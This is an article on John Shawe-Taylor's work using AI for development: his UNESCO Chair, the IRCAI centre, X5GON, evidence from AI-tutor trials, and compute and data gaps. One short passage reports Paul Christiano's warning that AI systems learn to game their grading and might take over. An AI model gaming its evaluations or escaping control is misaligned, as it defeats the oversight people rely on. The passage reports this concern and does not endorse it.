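# John Shawe-Taylor on AI for sustainable development

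## Who is John Shawe-Taylor, and how did he come to work on AI for development?

John Shawe-Taylor is a British computer scientist who became known for his work on the theory of machine learning and later turned to using artificial intelligence (AI) for international development. He mainly argues that AI is a tool, that people should use it to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and that poorer countries should help build it. He took up a UNESCO Chair at University College London (UCL) in 2018 and directs a research centre in Slovenia that works on the same goals.

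Shawe-Taylor gave an interview in Nairobi in April 2019 for a programme on AI for development, AI4D's *John Shawe-Taylor, University College London* (2019). He called AI "a very sophisticated tool" and warned against thinking of it "as somehow taking over". He added that it carries "many, many risks" and that people already misuse it. In a second interview that year, Synced's *Humans Don't Realize How Biased They Are Until AI Reproduces the Same Bias* (2019), he described African networks that were training a broad base of AI researchers and practitioners, and called this "the right way to tackle the application of AI".

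The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals that the UN's member states adopted in 2015 and aim to reach by 2030. They cover poverty, hunger, health, schooling, clean water, climate and other areas, and include 169 targets. Each target has one or more indicators, which are agreed measures of progress. For example, one education target is that all children complete good primary and secondary schooling, and its main indicator is the share of children who reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics. Shawe-Taylor and his co-authors often call the indicators KPIs (key performance indicators), a term from business.

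He has worked on the goals mainly through two kinds of body linked to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. One is the UNESCO Chair, a university post with a supporting team that UNESCO recognises for work in one field. The holder does not speak for UNESCO. In Britain, the Chairs also advise the UK National Commission for UNESCO and the government on policy and review applications to UNESCO, according to the commission's *Chair on Artificial Intelligence at University College London*. Shawe-Taylor told Synced that the role gave him access to UNESCO's support and was otherwise "quite open-ended".

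The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Slovenia is a category 2 centre, which means it works under UNESCO's auspices but isn't legally part of it. Its own publicity has sometimes blurred this distinction. *Introduction to IRCAI* (Shawe-Taylor, Črnko and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides for the centre's launch, describes it as "the UNESCO AI arm" and, a few lines later, as independent, which is closer to its legal position.

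### From learning theory to Nairobi

Shawe-Taylor trained in mathematics. He took his doctorate at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 1986, became a professor of computing science in 1996 and moved to the University of Southampton in 2003 to lead a research group, according to the Data Science Summer School's *Speaker Details* (2019). He has been at UCL since 2006.

His main field is statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule that fits a sample of data will also hold for new data. He is best known for kernel methods, which use a measure of similarity between data points to let an algorithm designed to find straight-line patterns find curved ones too. The most famous is the support vector machine, which sorts items into two classes by placing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. He and Nello Cristianini wrote two standard textbooks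 on these methods, published in 2000 and 2004.

These books came out when most researchers did not trust neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, to work reliably outside the laboratory. Shawe-Taylor had started out in neural networks. He told Synced that people then did not understand or train them well enough, and that it seemed better to develop principled methods and better tools for analysing them. He thought the later success of deep learning owed something to that groundwork.

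He does not explain in either interview what first drew him to development work. The nearest thing to an intellectual link with his earlier research is a remark to Synced about cost. He said that large companies can afford to try hundreds of variants of a system until one works, but people in developing countries cannot, so the theoretical challenge is to find methods that researchers understand well enough to get right with fewer attempts. This view fits his background in kernel methods, though he did not draw the connection himself.

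Shawe-Taylor coordinated several large European research projects, including NeuroCOLT, on the theory of neural computation and learning, and PASCAL, a "network of excellence" in pattern analysis and statistical modelling that had 57 partners, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO. Another European project, X5GON, used AI to search free teaching materials from around the world for the video or document best suited to each learner. In its launch programme, IRCAI (2021) traced its origins to these European networks, to a long tradition of AI research in Slovenia and to "almost a decade of activities with UNESCO". If that is right, the work with UNESCO began well before he had a UNESCO title.

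Shawe-Taylor came to AI for development partly through the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British charity that works on AI for education and for the SDGs. He was a director of the foundation in 2019. With UNESCO and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder of research in developing countries, the foundation supported a survey of what African governments needed to deal with AI. The governments that replied asked for help with standards, policy advice, training, networks and gender equality.

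The UNESCO Chair followed in 2018. Its brief is to study AI as a "driver and component" of ways to reach the SDGs, according to *UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an entry by Orbicom, a network of UNESCO Chairs in communication. The listed objectives are mostly about persuasion and organisation: to present AI's potential, put the subject on national and international agendas and build a community of researchers. A more demanding objective is to evaluate "critical success and failure factors". Shawe-Taylor and his co-chair, Maria Perez-Ortiz, led the development of a master's degree in AI for Sustainable Development, which UCL launched in October 2022. The UK National Commission for UNESCO credits the Chair with contributing to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of non-binding standards for member states.

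Shawe-Taylor gave the first of the two interviews at the April 2019 workshop in Nairobi. The workshop was meant to start a network of excellence in AI for development in sub-Saharan Africa, an African counterpart to the networks he had run in Europe. According to the description accompanying VideoLectures' recording of the interview, participants spent three days working on policy and regulation, skills, and applications of AI in Africa. The IDRC paid for the programme. Shawe-Taylor told Synced that he did not want the project to stay within Africa, and that he and his colleagues had applied for British funding to build an education system with South American and Indian partners as well.

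### IRCAI

All of UNESCO's member states approved the new centre at the organisation's General Conference that November, according to the Government of Slovenia's *International Research Center on Artificial Intelligence will hold an online event* (2021). The Slovenian government then established it at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a large public research institute in Ljubljana. The UK National Commission for UNESCO says that it is the first category 2 institute to deal directly with AI, and that Shawe-Taylor's Chair helped to set it up.

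In the launch slides, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues present IRCAI as a "coordination point, funding route, and exploitation accelerator" for uses of AI that serve the SDGs. It was meant to bring researchers together, find them money and help them turn results into working products and companies. Committees of AI specialists and subject experts would review projects from anywhere in the world, approve some and rank them for funding. IRCAI had five committees by the launch, on climate, education, health care, assistive technology and the circular economy (the reuse of materials that would otherwise become waste).

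The plans were large for a centre six months old. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues grouped them into four programmes:

- **Capacity building:** prizes, a yearly world day for AI and an international AI Olympiad.
- **Science:** an academic journal and a network of research centres across the global South.
- **Validation:** a clearinghouse to check the ethics and quality of AI systems, and a help desk for governments.
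- **Funding:** a fund for start-ups, and social impact bonds, under which an investor pays for a programme and a government or other funder repays the investor if it achieves agreed results.

At this stage most of these were intentions, and the slides are full of the phrase "aims to". The journal, at least, did appear.

The pandemic had delayed the public launch, which took place online on 29 and 30 March 2021. Slovenia's president spoke, as did UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay (2021), who welcomed "a very important new member to the UNESCO family". IRCAI (2021) counted 1,083 registered participants from 123 countries. About two-thirds of them (712) came from Europe and North America. Another 134, about one in eight, came from African states, 94 from Asia-Pacific states, 73 from Arab states, and 70 from Latin America and the Caribbean.

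The low figure for Asia and the Pacific, home to more than half of the world's people, stands out more than the African one. Shawe-Taylor and his colleagues already had contacts in Africa, and the first day's main panel was made up of speakers from African AI communities. Registrations for an online event are a weak measure of who takes part in building AI, but they suggest that a centre founded to bring the global South into the work began with an audience mostly from the North.

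On the first day, Shawe-Taylor gave a talk titled "History, Status, Ecosystem, Vision, Network and work with UNESCO". He described the events that led to the centre's founding and the results of its first months, and invited the audience to join the projects on its website. In the only sentence IRCAI quotes from him, he said the centre had "already established active cooperation with a wide range of international organizations" and meant to extend it. Later that day Davor Orlić, the centre's chief operations officer, announced the Global Top 100, a planned list of promising AI projects for the SDGs. Shawe-Taylor opened and closed the second day, when colleagues presented the technical work.

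### His posts in 2026

Several biographies of Shawe-Taylor are out of date. Orbicom's July 2023 entry, for instance, lists him as head of UCL's computer science department, a post he left in 2019.

IRCAI (2026) names Shawe-Taylor as its director in an account of its sixth anniversary, published in May 2026. He introduced the centre's mission and future direction at the anniversary. IRCAI's *Team* page lists him as "Head of IRCAI". The centre looks secure for now, since UNESCO has extended its status for another eight years.

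It is a little less certain that Shawe-Taylor still holds the UCL Chair. IRCAI (2025) referred to him by that title in February 2025, when he co-organised a workshop on AI, ethics and democracy alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Slides that IRCAI staff presented the following month listed him as Chairholder and as a trustee of Knowledge 4 All. The centre's notices from 2026 mention only his directorship. In them, the centre also celebrates a different UNESCO Chair that is easy to confuse with his, on the ethics of AI and education, which Wayne Holmes of IRCAI and Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University hold jointly.

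### Where his views are on record

Shawe-Taylor has published more than 300 papers but has made rather few statements about development that are plainly his own. The two interviews from 2019 are the most useful, though both need some care. The printed text of the Nairobi interview is a rough transcript, in which he hopes that AI will improve people's "educational revision". He surely meant "educational provision", the phrase used in a nearly identical sentence on the UK National Commission for UNESCO's page. Synced edited its interview for length and clarity. Both interviews date from more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so neither can show what he thinks of the chatbots that have since made AI familiar to the public.

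The commission's page quotes him briefly on education, which he calls his "blue sky project", and on Humane AI, a European initiative to place people at the centre of AI research. He endorses the initiative and describes its approach as the one that marks his own ambitions for AI. He had told Synced that by human-centred AI he meant systems that empower people to do what they want, rather than systems that take decisions for them and leave them bored.

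Other texts are joint or institutional. A policy chapter he wrote with co-authors, published in 2023, sets out a manifesto on data and measurement, and journal pieces followed in 2024. The launch slides have four names on them. A co-written text is evidence of what he was willing to sign, but not of which ideas in it were his. IRCAI's own announcements are even weaker evidence of his views. In September 2026, when technology executives were calling for slower development of advanced AI, IRCAI (2026) argued that the world needed "not less science" but much more research into how to develop AI safely and in the public interest. He directs the centre and may well agree, but the summary of that argument does not attribute it to him.

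VideoLectures, a free archive of academic talks, has a *John Shawe-Taylor* page. It lists a half-hour talk on AI in education from July 2020, the launch presentation, a short keynote from July 2021, and a summary from October 2025 of lessons from an educational project called ASEFClassNet18. The viewing figures suggest that he is better known for his work on kernel methods. A two-hour lecture on that subject, posted in July 2024, has had 1,524 views, compared with 90 for the talk on education and 78 for the one on IRCAI.

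His more recent appearances have covered similar themes. In a November 2024 video interview, the AI-on-Demand Platform's *John Shawe-Taylor* (2024), he discussed Europe's cultural diversity and ways to bring communities together. His talk at the Paris workshop was on "Human-centric AI and Education". In April 2026 he took part in a forum at Fudan University in Shanghai. IRCAI (2026) reported that participants discussed the governance of AI and the part research institutions can play in an inclusive digital society, but did not quote him.

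## What does he think AI can do for poorer countries?

Shawe-Taylor expects AI to help poorer countries in two main ways. It can help people understand their problems well enough to act on them, and it can bring good education to far more learners. He set out both ideas in his short Nairobi interview of April 2019, where he mostly stated his views without arguing for them.

He told AI4D that AI offers "huge upsides" across the areas the SDGs cover. The first benefit he named was that people could use AI to understand a problem properly and see how best to tackle it. He mentioned climate change, new ways of producing fuel, and recycling, but described no particular project. A few months later he was a little more specific, telling Synced that the African network he was helping to build would offer researchers training, resources and perhaps computers, and "the discipline of how to collect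 the data and set up the problem". This suggests that some of the benefit comes from deciding what to measure, before any algorithm runs.

That same year, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) reviewed published evidence on the 169 SDG targets in a preprint, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, and judged by expert consensus whether AI might help or hinder each one. They concluded that it could help with 128 targets and hinder 58. The figures total more than 169 because AI can do both to the same target. For example, satellite images can show governments where the poorest people live, but AI may also make it harder for those people to find work by raising the qualifications that employers demand.

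These counts show how many targets AI might affect but not how much good it would do, since a target counted whether the likely effect was large or small. Vinuesa and colleagues also warned that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good results, and that many of the studies relied on prototypes or laboratory conditions. They found only a handful of examples from countries without strong AI research, so although Shawe-Taylor's optimism was common in 2019, little of the evidence for it came from the poorer countries he was talking about.

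### The argument about education

Shawe-Taylor said that education was the use of AI he would focus on most. His argument runs as follows:

1. Good teaching material already exists.
2. There is so much of it that learners struggle to find what suits their level, understanding and interests.
3. AI can find it for them, so that they learn at their own level and pace and in the direction they choose.
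4. They gain the skills for jobs that are available, and their society benefits.

He put education first because he thought progress there would contribute to "all the other sustainable goals". This is plausible because schooling affects health, income and much else.

The weaker part of the argument is its diagnosis, which treats poor education largely as a search problem. A better search tool mainly helps a motivated learner who has a device, a connection and good material in a language they read. Shawe-Taylor acknowledged much of this in papers he later co-wrote. *Could AI Democratise Education?* (Bulathwela, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021) describes access to education as mainly a political and social issue that AI is unlikely to solve alone. It adds that open teaching materials are unevenly spread across languages and regions, so the claim that good material exists is less true for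 some of the learners he most wanted to reach.

He also co-wrote an expanded version with a blunter title, *Artificial Intelligence Alone Will Not Democratise Education* (2024). The 2021 paper had proposed three foundations for AI in education: open materials, a shared map of knowledge, and AI that leaves people in control. In the later version, he and his co-authors added regulation and urged funders to prioritise people who have no access to education at all.

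### How X5GON was meant to work

Shawe-Taylor and his partners tried to build the matching system in a project called X5GON. The name stands for a global network of open educational resources, which are teaching materials that anyone may reuse, adapt and share. The "X5" means that the network is cross-modal, cross-cultural, cross-lingual, cross-domain and cross-site.

Bulathwela and colleagues describe how such a system works. Software gathers lectures and documents from many collections, transcribes the speech and translates the text. It identifies the topics in each item and links them to Wikipedia articles. This gives all the items a common set of labels, so a lecture in Slovenian and a textbook chapter in English can both appear under "photosynthesis". The system then estimates what a learner knows and wants from what they tell it and how they use the material, and recommends what to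 study next.

By 2021, open collections held more than 100,000 items that people had curated and AI had helped to translate and label. Bulathwela and colleagues said that the available translation systems were only marginally better than "humanly-acceptable", well short of what teaching needs. They also said that most of the material AI had gathered was in widely spoken European languages.

### The five-year forecast

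In Nairobi, Shawe-Taylor thought systems of this kind were attainable within about five years, or by the spring of 2024. His forecast about the technology was good. Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

More recent AI tutors can match human tutors in some settings. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring in a randomized trial of students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Most of the students were aged 18 to 23. Those with AI tutors and those with human tutors made equivalent gains.

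However, X5GON, the system Shawe-Taylor was building, searched for existing explanations, whereas these chatbots write new ones on request. He had also become more cautious by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, when he, Bulathwela and colleagues wrote that a lifelong learning companion "may be further down the line than we think". Their companion was more ambitious than a homework helper, since it would work across languages, cultures and special needs throughout a person's life. Even so, his 2019 forecast has held up better than the joint paper's caution.

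### Do people learn more?

Even a capable tutor may teach people very little if they don't use it, or use it badly. Researchers usually express learning gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of one SD would take an average student past about 84% of their peers. Bulathwela and colleagues cited a claim that personalised learning can raise an average student's results by around two SD. Later trials suggest much smaller gains, even from human tutors. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) put the average effect of tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 SD, which is still among the largest effects of anything schools do.

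The trial most relevant to Shawe-Taylor's argument took place in Sierra Leone between October and December 2025. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. The version they used asks guiding questions and seldom gives answers. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons.

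The Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.5 SD. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) equated the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is large partly because students in low- and middle-income countries typically progress slowly. The conversion implies that an ordinary year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD.

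The gains were also larger for students who began with stronger mathematics. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below average, compared with about 0.45 SD for one who started one SD above. The whole benefit came from grade 8, where the gain was about 0.35 SD. In grade 7, the Gemini classes did slightly worse than the others, though only 16 classes took part. Google acknowledges that new classroom technology often widens gaps between students. The gap between stronger and weaker students is the trial's most troubling result for Shawe-Taylor, who wanted AI to bring good education to "the masses".

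Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and mark the tests. A bigger limitation is that the comparison classes had no tablets or computers for these lessons and did not follow the same lesson format. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the devices, the paired work or the extra planning. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems, and a government copying the programme would have to pay for this support. Google itself says the teachers contributed as much as Gemini did.

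A trial in 11 Ghanaian schools, cited by Oreopoulos and Low, also offers some support. Students gained about 0.36 standard deviations from two sessions a week at school with Rori, a mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp. Neither African trial followed students into work, so neither tested the last part of Shawe-Taylor's argument, that better learning leads to available jobs.

Oreopoulos and Low ran their own trial over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions. The researchers randomly chose some year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available beside each exercise. The others continued with teachers' lessons and other software. Khan Academy used students' test scores to set exercises at their current level, which is close to the matching Shawe-Taylor had in mind.

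Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. That is about the gain to expect from earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the exercises may explain most of it. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

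A trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university had a worse result. Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported it in October 2026 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. When they compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the tutor. Across all courses, the estimated fall was 0.29 SD, with less statistical certainty. Students with access also participated much less in their courses' online activities. The estimated losses were greater for first-generation students, whose families have no history of university study, which is another warning about inequality.

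AI can help university students too, if their teachers plan how to use it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Most of the tests were supervised paper exams, so students could not just have a chatbot do the work. The good results in this trial and the one in Sierra Leone suggest that the teacher's role matters a great deal. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the tutor that Liu and colleagues studied was also built into its courses.

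The American trials are weaker evidence about poorer countries, where students might otherwise have a crowded class or a teacher who barely knows the subject. But they show that access by itself can achieve little. The evidence so far supports a narrower version of Shawe-Taylor's claim: AI can help students in poorer countries learn more when teachers organise its use, but without extra effort it may help the strongest students most.

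### Human-centred AI

The Tennessee results are also relevant to human-centred AI, which Shawe-Taylor described to Synced as "AI in service to humans". Asked about job losses, he said that everyone would gain if workers were trained for more interesting jobs. He thought the real question was how quickly societies could retrain people and create new jobs. He hoped that people working with AI would do things that neither could do before.

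In education, he wanted AI to make learning exciting. He said even the most advanced school systems had not worked out how to do this. He hoped people would keep learning long after they had their certificates. Teachers in the Sierra Leone trial described students rushing to class and asking for more time with Gemini, but the trial lasted only nine weeks, and some of this enthusiasm may have been for the novelty.

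Bulathwela and colleagues turned the principle into a design rule: learners should be able to question and correct the system's picture of them, and should ultimately decide when and how to use it. Khanmigo largely let students decide when to ask for help, and most of them didn't use it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to start automatically. A system that leaves every choice to the learner may therefore do least for students who are reluctant to ask for help. Bulathwela and colleagues also suggest a way around this, which is to use AI to extend what teachers can do. In Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions, 69% of students in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for.

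Shawe-Taylor returned to the subject with the computer scientist Frank Dignum in "Human-centric AI and Education", a four-page position paper in the first issue of IRCAI's Journal of Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development, published in 2024. IRCAI (2024) summarised the issue's two position papers together, saying they argue that AI can make education more democratic if designers use it to preserve and enrich people's abilities and cultural diversity, and avoid "human deskilling and technological colonialism". Those last two concerns probably come more from the other paper, by the philosopher Vanessa Nurock, because the journal lists both as keywords for her paper and neither for Shawe-Taylor and Dignum's.

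### Is AI only a tool?

In Nairobi, Shawe-Taylor insisted that AI is a tool and is not taking over, which fits his wish to keep people in charge. He told AI4D that people should counter misuse with both their own intelligence and AI. He also thought it healthy that AI was making people reconsider who they are. He didn't explain why he ruled out a takeover, and his words read partly as advice about how people should treat AI.

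Some leading researchers now think that treating AI as a tool will not ensure that it remains one. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He is concerned that developers reward AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, said that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Shawe-Taylor does not appear to have publicly revised his 2019 view or answered these warnings.

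## Why does he think poorer countries could be left behind?

Shawe-Taylor gives three reasons to expect poorer countries to get less from AI than rich ones. In his 2019 interview with Synced, he said that they cannot pay for the trial and error that large companies rely on, and that most of the available data describes Western life. In the 2023 policy chapter, he and two colleagues wrote that systems designed in rich countries may not suit the places that receive them.

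He does not appear to have said outright that AI will widen inequality between countries, though this is easy to infer from his arguments. In Nairobi he warned AI4D about AI's risks and misuse but did not mention a gap between countries. The UK National Commission for UNESCO says his team is developing AI that can "reduce inequality", but those are the commission's words.

### The cost of trial and error

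Before training a neural network, engineers have to choose settings such as its size and how quickly it adjusts to new examples. Theory gives only rough guidance, so they train many versions and keep the best. Shawe-Taylor described this to Synced as "throwing an enormous amount of computation and data" at problems, and his remedy was better-understood methods that need fewer attempts.

As an invented example, suppose a university team wants a system that recognises crop diseases in photographs. Each training run takes 10 hours on a processor rented at $2 an hour, so it costs $20. Trying 200 versions would cost $4,000. If a better method found a good version in 5 runs, the team would pay $100.

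The saving comes only from doing fewer runs, so it doesn't help a team that can't afford even one. Almost everyone who might want to build a leading language model is in that position. In *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger*, Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues (2025) estimate that training such a model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That would supply roughly half a million people in Ethiopia for a year, at the average consumption they give for the country.

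Recent figures on who holds the world's AI compute support his worry. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries, rich and poor, share the remaining 18% or so. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though Epoch AI cautions that its data doesn't include every chip owner.

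Africa has very little of this capacity. Tredger (2026), in *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*, reports that Cassava Technologies recently opened a facility in Cape Town with 2,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If each of Cassava's chips matched an H100, the facility would have about 1/8,500 of the world's total. A Cassava executive said it was "not enough". He sells data-centre capacity and would be expected to say so, but the facility's tiny share of the total supports his claim.

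Computing is also far more expensive in African countries than in Germany or Britain, according to a study by Canada's IDRC, which funded the Nairobi programme. According to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026), IDRC's president reported the finding at a summit session in February 2026. Verdadero and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources.

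Some evidence also supports his remedy. Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its developers achieved this largely by selecting and cleaning their data more carefully. Verdadero and colleagues found that small specialised models used up to 90% less energy than a large general one on repetitive tasks such as translation, while performing well. Their figure excludes the energy used to develop the models.

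Shawe-Taylor did not co-write *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger*, which UNESCO published. Its six authors include his co-chair, Pérez-Ortiz, and several of them work at UCL.

Better methods reduce the resources needed to build AI systems, but they may not narrow the gap, because large companies can adopt them too and use the resources they save to build still larger systems. His remedy therefore works best for modest, local problems like the one the crop-disease system addresses, the kind he hoped the African network would take on.

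### Western data

Shawe-Taylor told Synced that existing datasets have a cultural bias, calling them "Western data informed with the Western way of seeing and doing things". An AI system learns the patterns common in its examples, so one trained on thousands of examples of gas cookers and few of charcoal stoves may not recognise a kitchen in rural Malawi. He thought data from other cultures would make systems more useful, since "you need to learn from data that is more relevant to the task".

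He saw bias as a human failing and said people don't realise how biased they are until an AI system reproduces their bias. He expected researchers to find ways to address the problem but thought "solving" was probably too strong a word.

The imbalance he described is still large. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said in February 2026 that high-income countries account for more than 80% of the world's datasets and sub-Saharan Africa for less than 2%, mostly from South Africa (Digital Watch, *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure*, 2026). Kim did not explain how the datasets were counted, so his figures are best treated as rough.

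Shawe-Taylor helped write *Challenging Systematic Prejudices*, a UNESCO and IRCAI study of what biased data can do, which lists 19 authors (van Niekerk, Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2024). The researchers tested GPT-2, ChatGPT and Llama 2 and found sexist word associations and cultural stereotypes, according to IRCAI's *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024). Llama 2 described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. Workplace Insight (2024) reported that the models also showed strong cultural bias when they wrote about British and Zulu people.

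Those models are now old, but in June 2026 UN Women warned that AI was still reproducing gender stereotypes, according to UN Geneva's *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (2026). The 2024 study only partly supports Shawe-Taylor's argument, though, because it was mainly about gender and measured how models portray people, not how well they serve them.

Many people in poorer countries still find Western systems useful. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the February session that young Kenyans are among the heaviest users of ChatGPT. He did not find this reassuring. He said that they ask it for emotional advice and that the answers should reflect their own cultures. RAI UK (2025), a British research programme on responsible AI, reported that some African customers preferred language models from abroad to African ones, while others rejected Western technology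 as neocolonial.

### Solutions from elsewhere

More data would not help much if a system's designers had misunderstood the problem. In *A Manifesto Concerning Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring Sustainable Development*, Shawe-Taylor, Miodovnik and Orlic warn that when developed nations bring ready-made solutions to remote problems, they can "very easily" solve the wrong problem or overlook a critical local condition. This may produce a poor solution or none, and people may then lose trust in the collaboration and in science generally. The three authors want local people to help define the problem, collect the data and develop the solution.

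They give no example of an imported system that failed. UNDP, the UN's development agency, describes one in its article *The Next Great Divergence* (2026). The One Laptop per Child programme delivered laptops to schools that lacked trained teachers, good local material and reliable internet, and many of the machines went unused or were misused.

Shawe-Taylor and colleagues do give Masakhane, a network of people who research language technology for African languages, as an example of local participation working. The name means "we build together" in isiZulu. Africa has about 2,000 languages, and translation software, voice assistants and chatbots work well in few of them.

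Volunteers started Masakhane in 2019 without funding. Chenai Chair, who directs the African Languages Hub that grew out of it, told one of the February 2026 panels that the volunteers began with Bible translations by Jehovah's Witnesses, which were among the few texts available in many African languages. Local researchers can do a lot with very little, but they need better data, because a system trained only on scripture may not learn words such as "vaccine". Masakhane also credits people who contribute data as co-authors of its research papers.

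Local knowledge matters even within a single language. The chair pointed out that the Shona she speaks in Harare differs from the Shona spoken elsewhere. An outside company could easily collect recordings only in Harare and believe it had covered the language.

Governments and foundations now pay for some of this work. The hub aims to build tools in 50 of the most widely spoken African languages and reach a billion people. Britain is supporting AI development in more than 40 African languages, and Microsoft and the Gates Foundation have joined a programme called Lingua Africa, which will fund language resources that communities govern themselves. Ankur Vora of the Gates Foundation said donors were stepping in because companies invest in languages that make them money, such as English and Mandarin. These plans and budgets show that funders accept the case for local participation, but they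 don't yet show that it produces better systems.

A useful system also doesn't have to be built locally. In the Sierra Leone trial, students learned more with a tutor that Google built, although their own teachers set the goals for each lesson. This suggests that local people need a real say in how a system is used more than they need to have built it.

### Is the gap between countries widening?

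UNDP's article drew on a longer report of the same name, published in December 2025. The report's principal author was Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). The title refers to the "Great Divergence" of the 19th century, when industrial countries grew far richer than the rest of the world.

For much of the past 50 years, many poorer countries have been catching up in health, education and income. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), which announced the report, warns that AI could reverse this progress unless governments act. According to UNDP, rich countries have more of the skills, connections and computing power that let people benefit from AI, and poorer ones are less able to cope with the disruption it brings.

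Adoption is already very uneven. About two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with around 5% in many low-income countries, according to the summary page of UNDP's report *The Next Great Divergence*. The same page says that nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, but that group includes some large countries that have adopted AI quickly. A simple division into rich and poor hides the differences among developing countries, and the poorest are the most likely to fall behind.

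A country can be left behind if it gains less from AI than others do, even if it doesn't become poorer. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, but the gain could be negligible without those reforms (Reuters, *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve*, 2026). The African Development Bank has warned that Africa is getting only limited benefits from the AI investment boom (Whitehead, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*, 2026).

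UNDP agrees with Shawe-Taylor about computing power, data and training, but it gives more weight to things he barely mentioned, such as electricity and internet access. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five of the region's rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. A cheaper way to train an AI system would make little difference to most of these people.

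### Can open-weight models close the gap?

Poorer countries may not need to train large models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model that was very expensive to build. A local team can then adjust it with their own data, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. This is a good reply to the argument about cost and a partial one to the argument about Western data. When Shawe-Taylor spoke to Synced in 2019, there was nothing like today's chatbots to download.

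Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told one of the February panels that top-performing open models were necessary but not sufficient for wider access to AI, and that they still lagged behind the best proprietary systems. To help them catch up, he proposed that each region train a shared model on its own cultural data and pass on only the changes to the parameters, so that the region kept control of its data. If enough regions took part, the model would be trained on material that no single company could get. The countries involved would still have to agree on how to run the project.

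A free model still needs chips and electricity. Small models can run on modest equipment, but serving a whole country requires a data centre, and a large one may draw 450 megawatts or more. RAI UK puts the power needs of a city in a developing country at about 2,000 megawatts, so one such centre could use more than a fifth of that. *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (Africa Confidential, August 2026) reported that a flagship Kenyan project had stalled, and linked this to the limits of electricity grids across the continent.

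Many users avoid the problem by renting computing power abroad. RAI UK found that small African firms choose free or cheap models and mostly use cloud systems from outside Africa, because local storage is very expensive or unavailable. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

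Open weights reduce this dependence but don't end it. A developer can't take back a model people have already downloaded, but it can decide not to publish the next one. The developer also chooses which languages to train the model on first. At the launch of the UNDP report, the journalist Katie Silver worried that countries might build Western-trained models into their national systems and then be unable to remove them, according to UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies*.

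### Training people or sharing computers
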